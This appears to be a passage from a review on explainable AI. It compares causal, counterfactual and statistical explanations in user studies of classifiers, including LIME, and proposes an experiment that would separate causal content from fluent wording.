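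A few experiments compare counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which say what produced an outcome. The direct comparisons below do not involve text.

Warren and colleagues (2023) used an AI system that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read explanations such as "John was over the limit because he drank many units". Others read counterfactual explanations, which said that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer. Participants who read counterfactuals reported more satisfaction and trust, but both kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of the system's outputs equally. Celar and Byrne (2023) found that counterfactuals had a practical advantage, because they brought people's own decisions about driving closer to the system's recommendations.

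Preferences can also depend on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations of a smart home's behavior, such as a lamp coming on unexpectedly. Participants preferred causal explanations when time was short, because the wording was simpler, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. The home followed fixed if-then rules, so the software could work out both kinds of explanation exactly, which is impossible for most text classifiers.

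For text, the closest comparison is in Hase and Bansal's study, which tested LIME and explanations that show steps towards a counterfactual. Neither reliably helped students predict the output of a film review classifier, and the confidence intervals are too wide to tell which was better.

None of these experiments tests the critics' claim, because both explanations in each comparison describe what affects the outcome. For example, "because he drank many units" and "if he had drunk fewer units" convey almost the same causal fact. Testing the claim would require a third group that read only a statistic, such as "most people of John's age were over the limit".

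### Separating causes from good prose

The experiment on fake reviews does not test the claim either, because its two explanations differed in too many ways. One was written in sentences, used clues that people already believed in, and came from a prompt asking for a convincing text, while the other was a set of colours from a different model. People might have preferred the sentences for any of these reasons, and no evidence shows that the sentences described what caused a verdict.

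The study of edited hotel reviews comes closer to comparing causal explanations with statistical ones, and its result fits poorly with the critics' argument. LIME's scores come from interventions, whereas the imitation model's weights are statistical associations, learned only from which words went with which BERT outputs in thousands of existing reviews. Yet those weights, together with the word lists, helped people control the classifier, while LIME did not.

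The result shows that people can make good use of a statistic when they can test it, but not that statistics are better than causes. The word lists described the classifier in general while LIME described one review at a time, and that difference alone could explain the result. Participants could also test each association by editing the review, which they did an average of 7.5 times per review, and so discover which words had an effect. Arora and colleagues didn't ask whether people found the explanations satisfying.

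None of the experiments described here separates the effect of causal content from the effect of fluent prose. An experiment that did would vary only the content and keep the format, length and style the same. For the newsgroup classifier, one group could read "Almost all training posts with the word 'Posting' were about atheism", and another "Without the word 'Posting', the classifier would have labelled this post Christian". The researchers would first check that both sentences were true. A third group could read an equally fluent sentence that named the wrong word. Everyone would then rate the explanation and predict the classifier's output for new posts. If the critics are right, the second sentence should satisfy people more than the first. If the third satisfied them as much as the second, the wording would be responsible, and only the predictions would show which readers had learned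 anything about the classifier.
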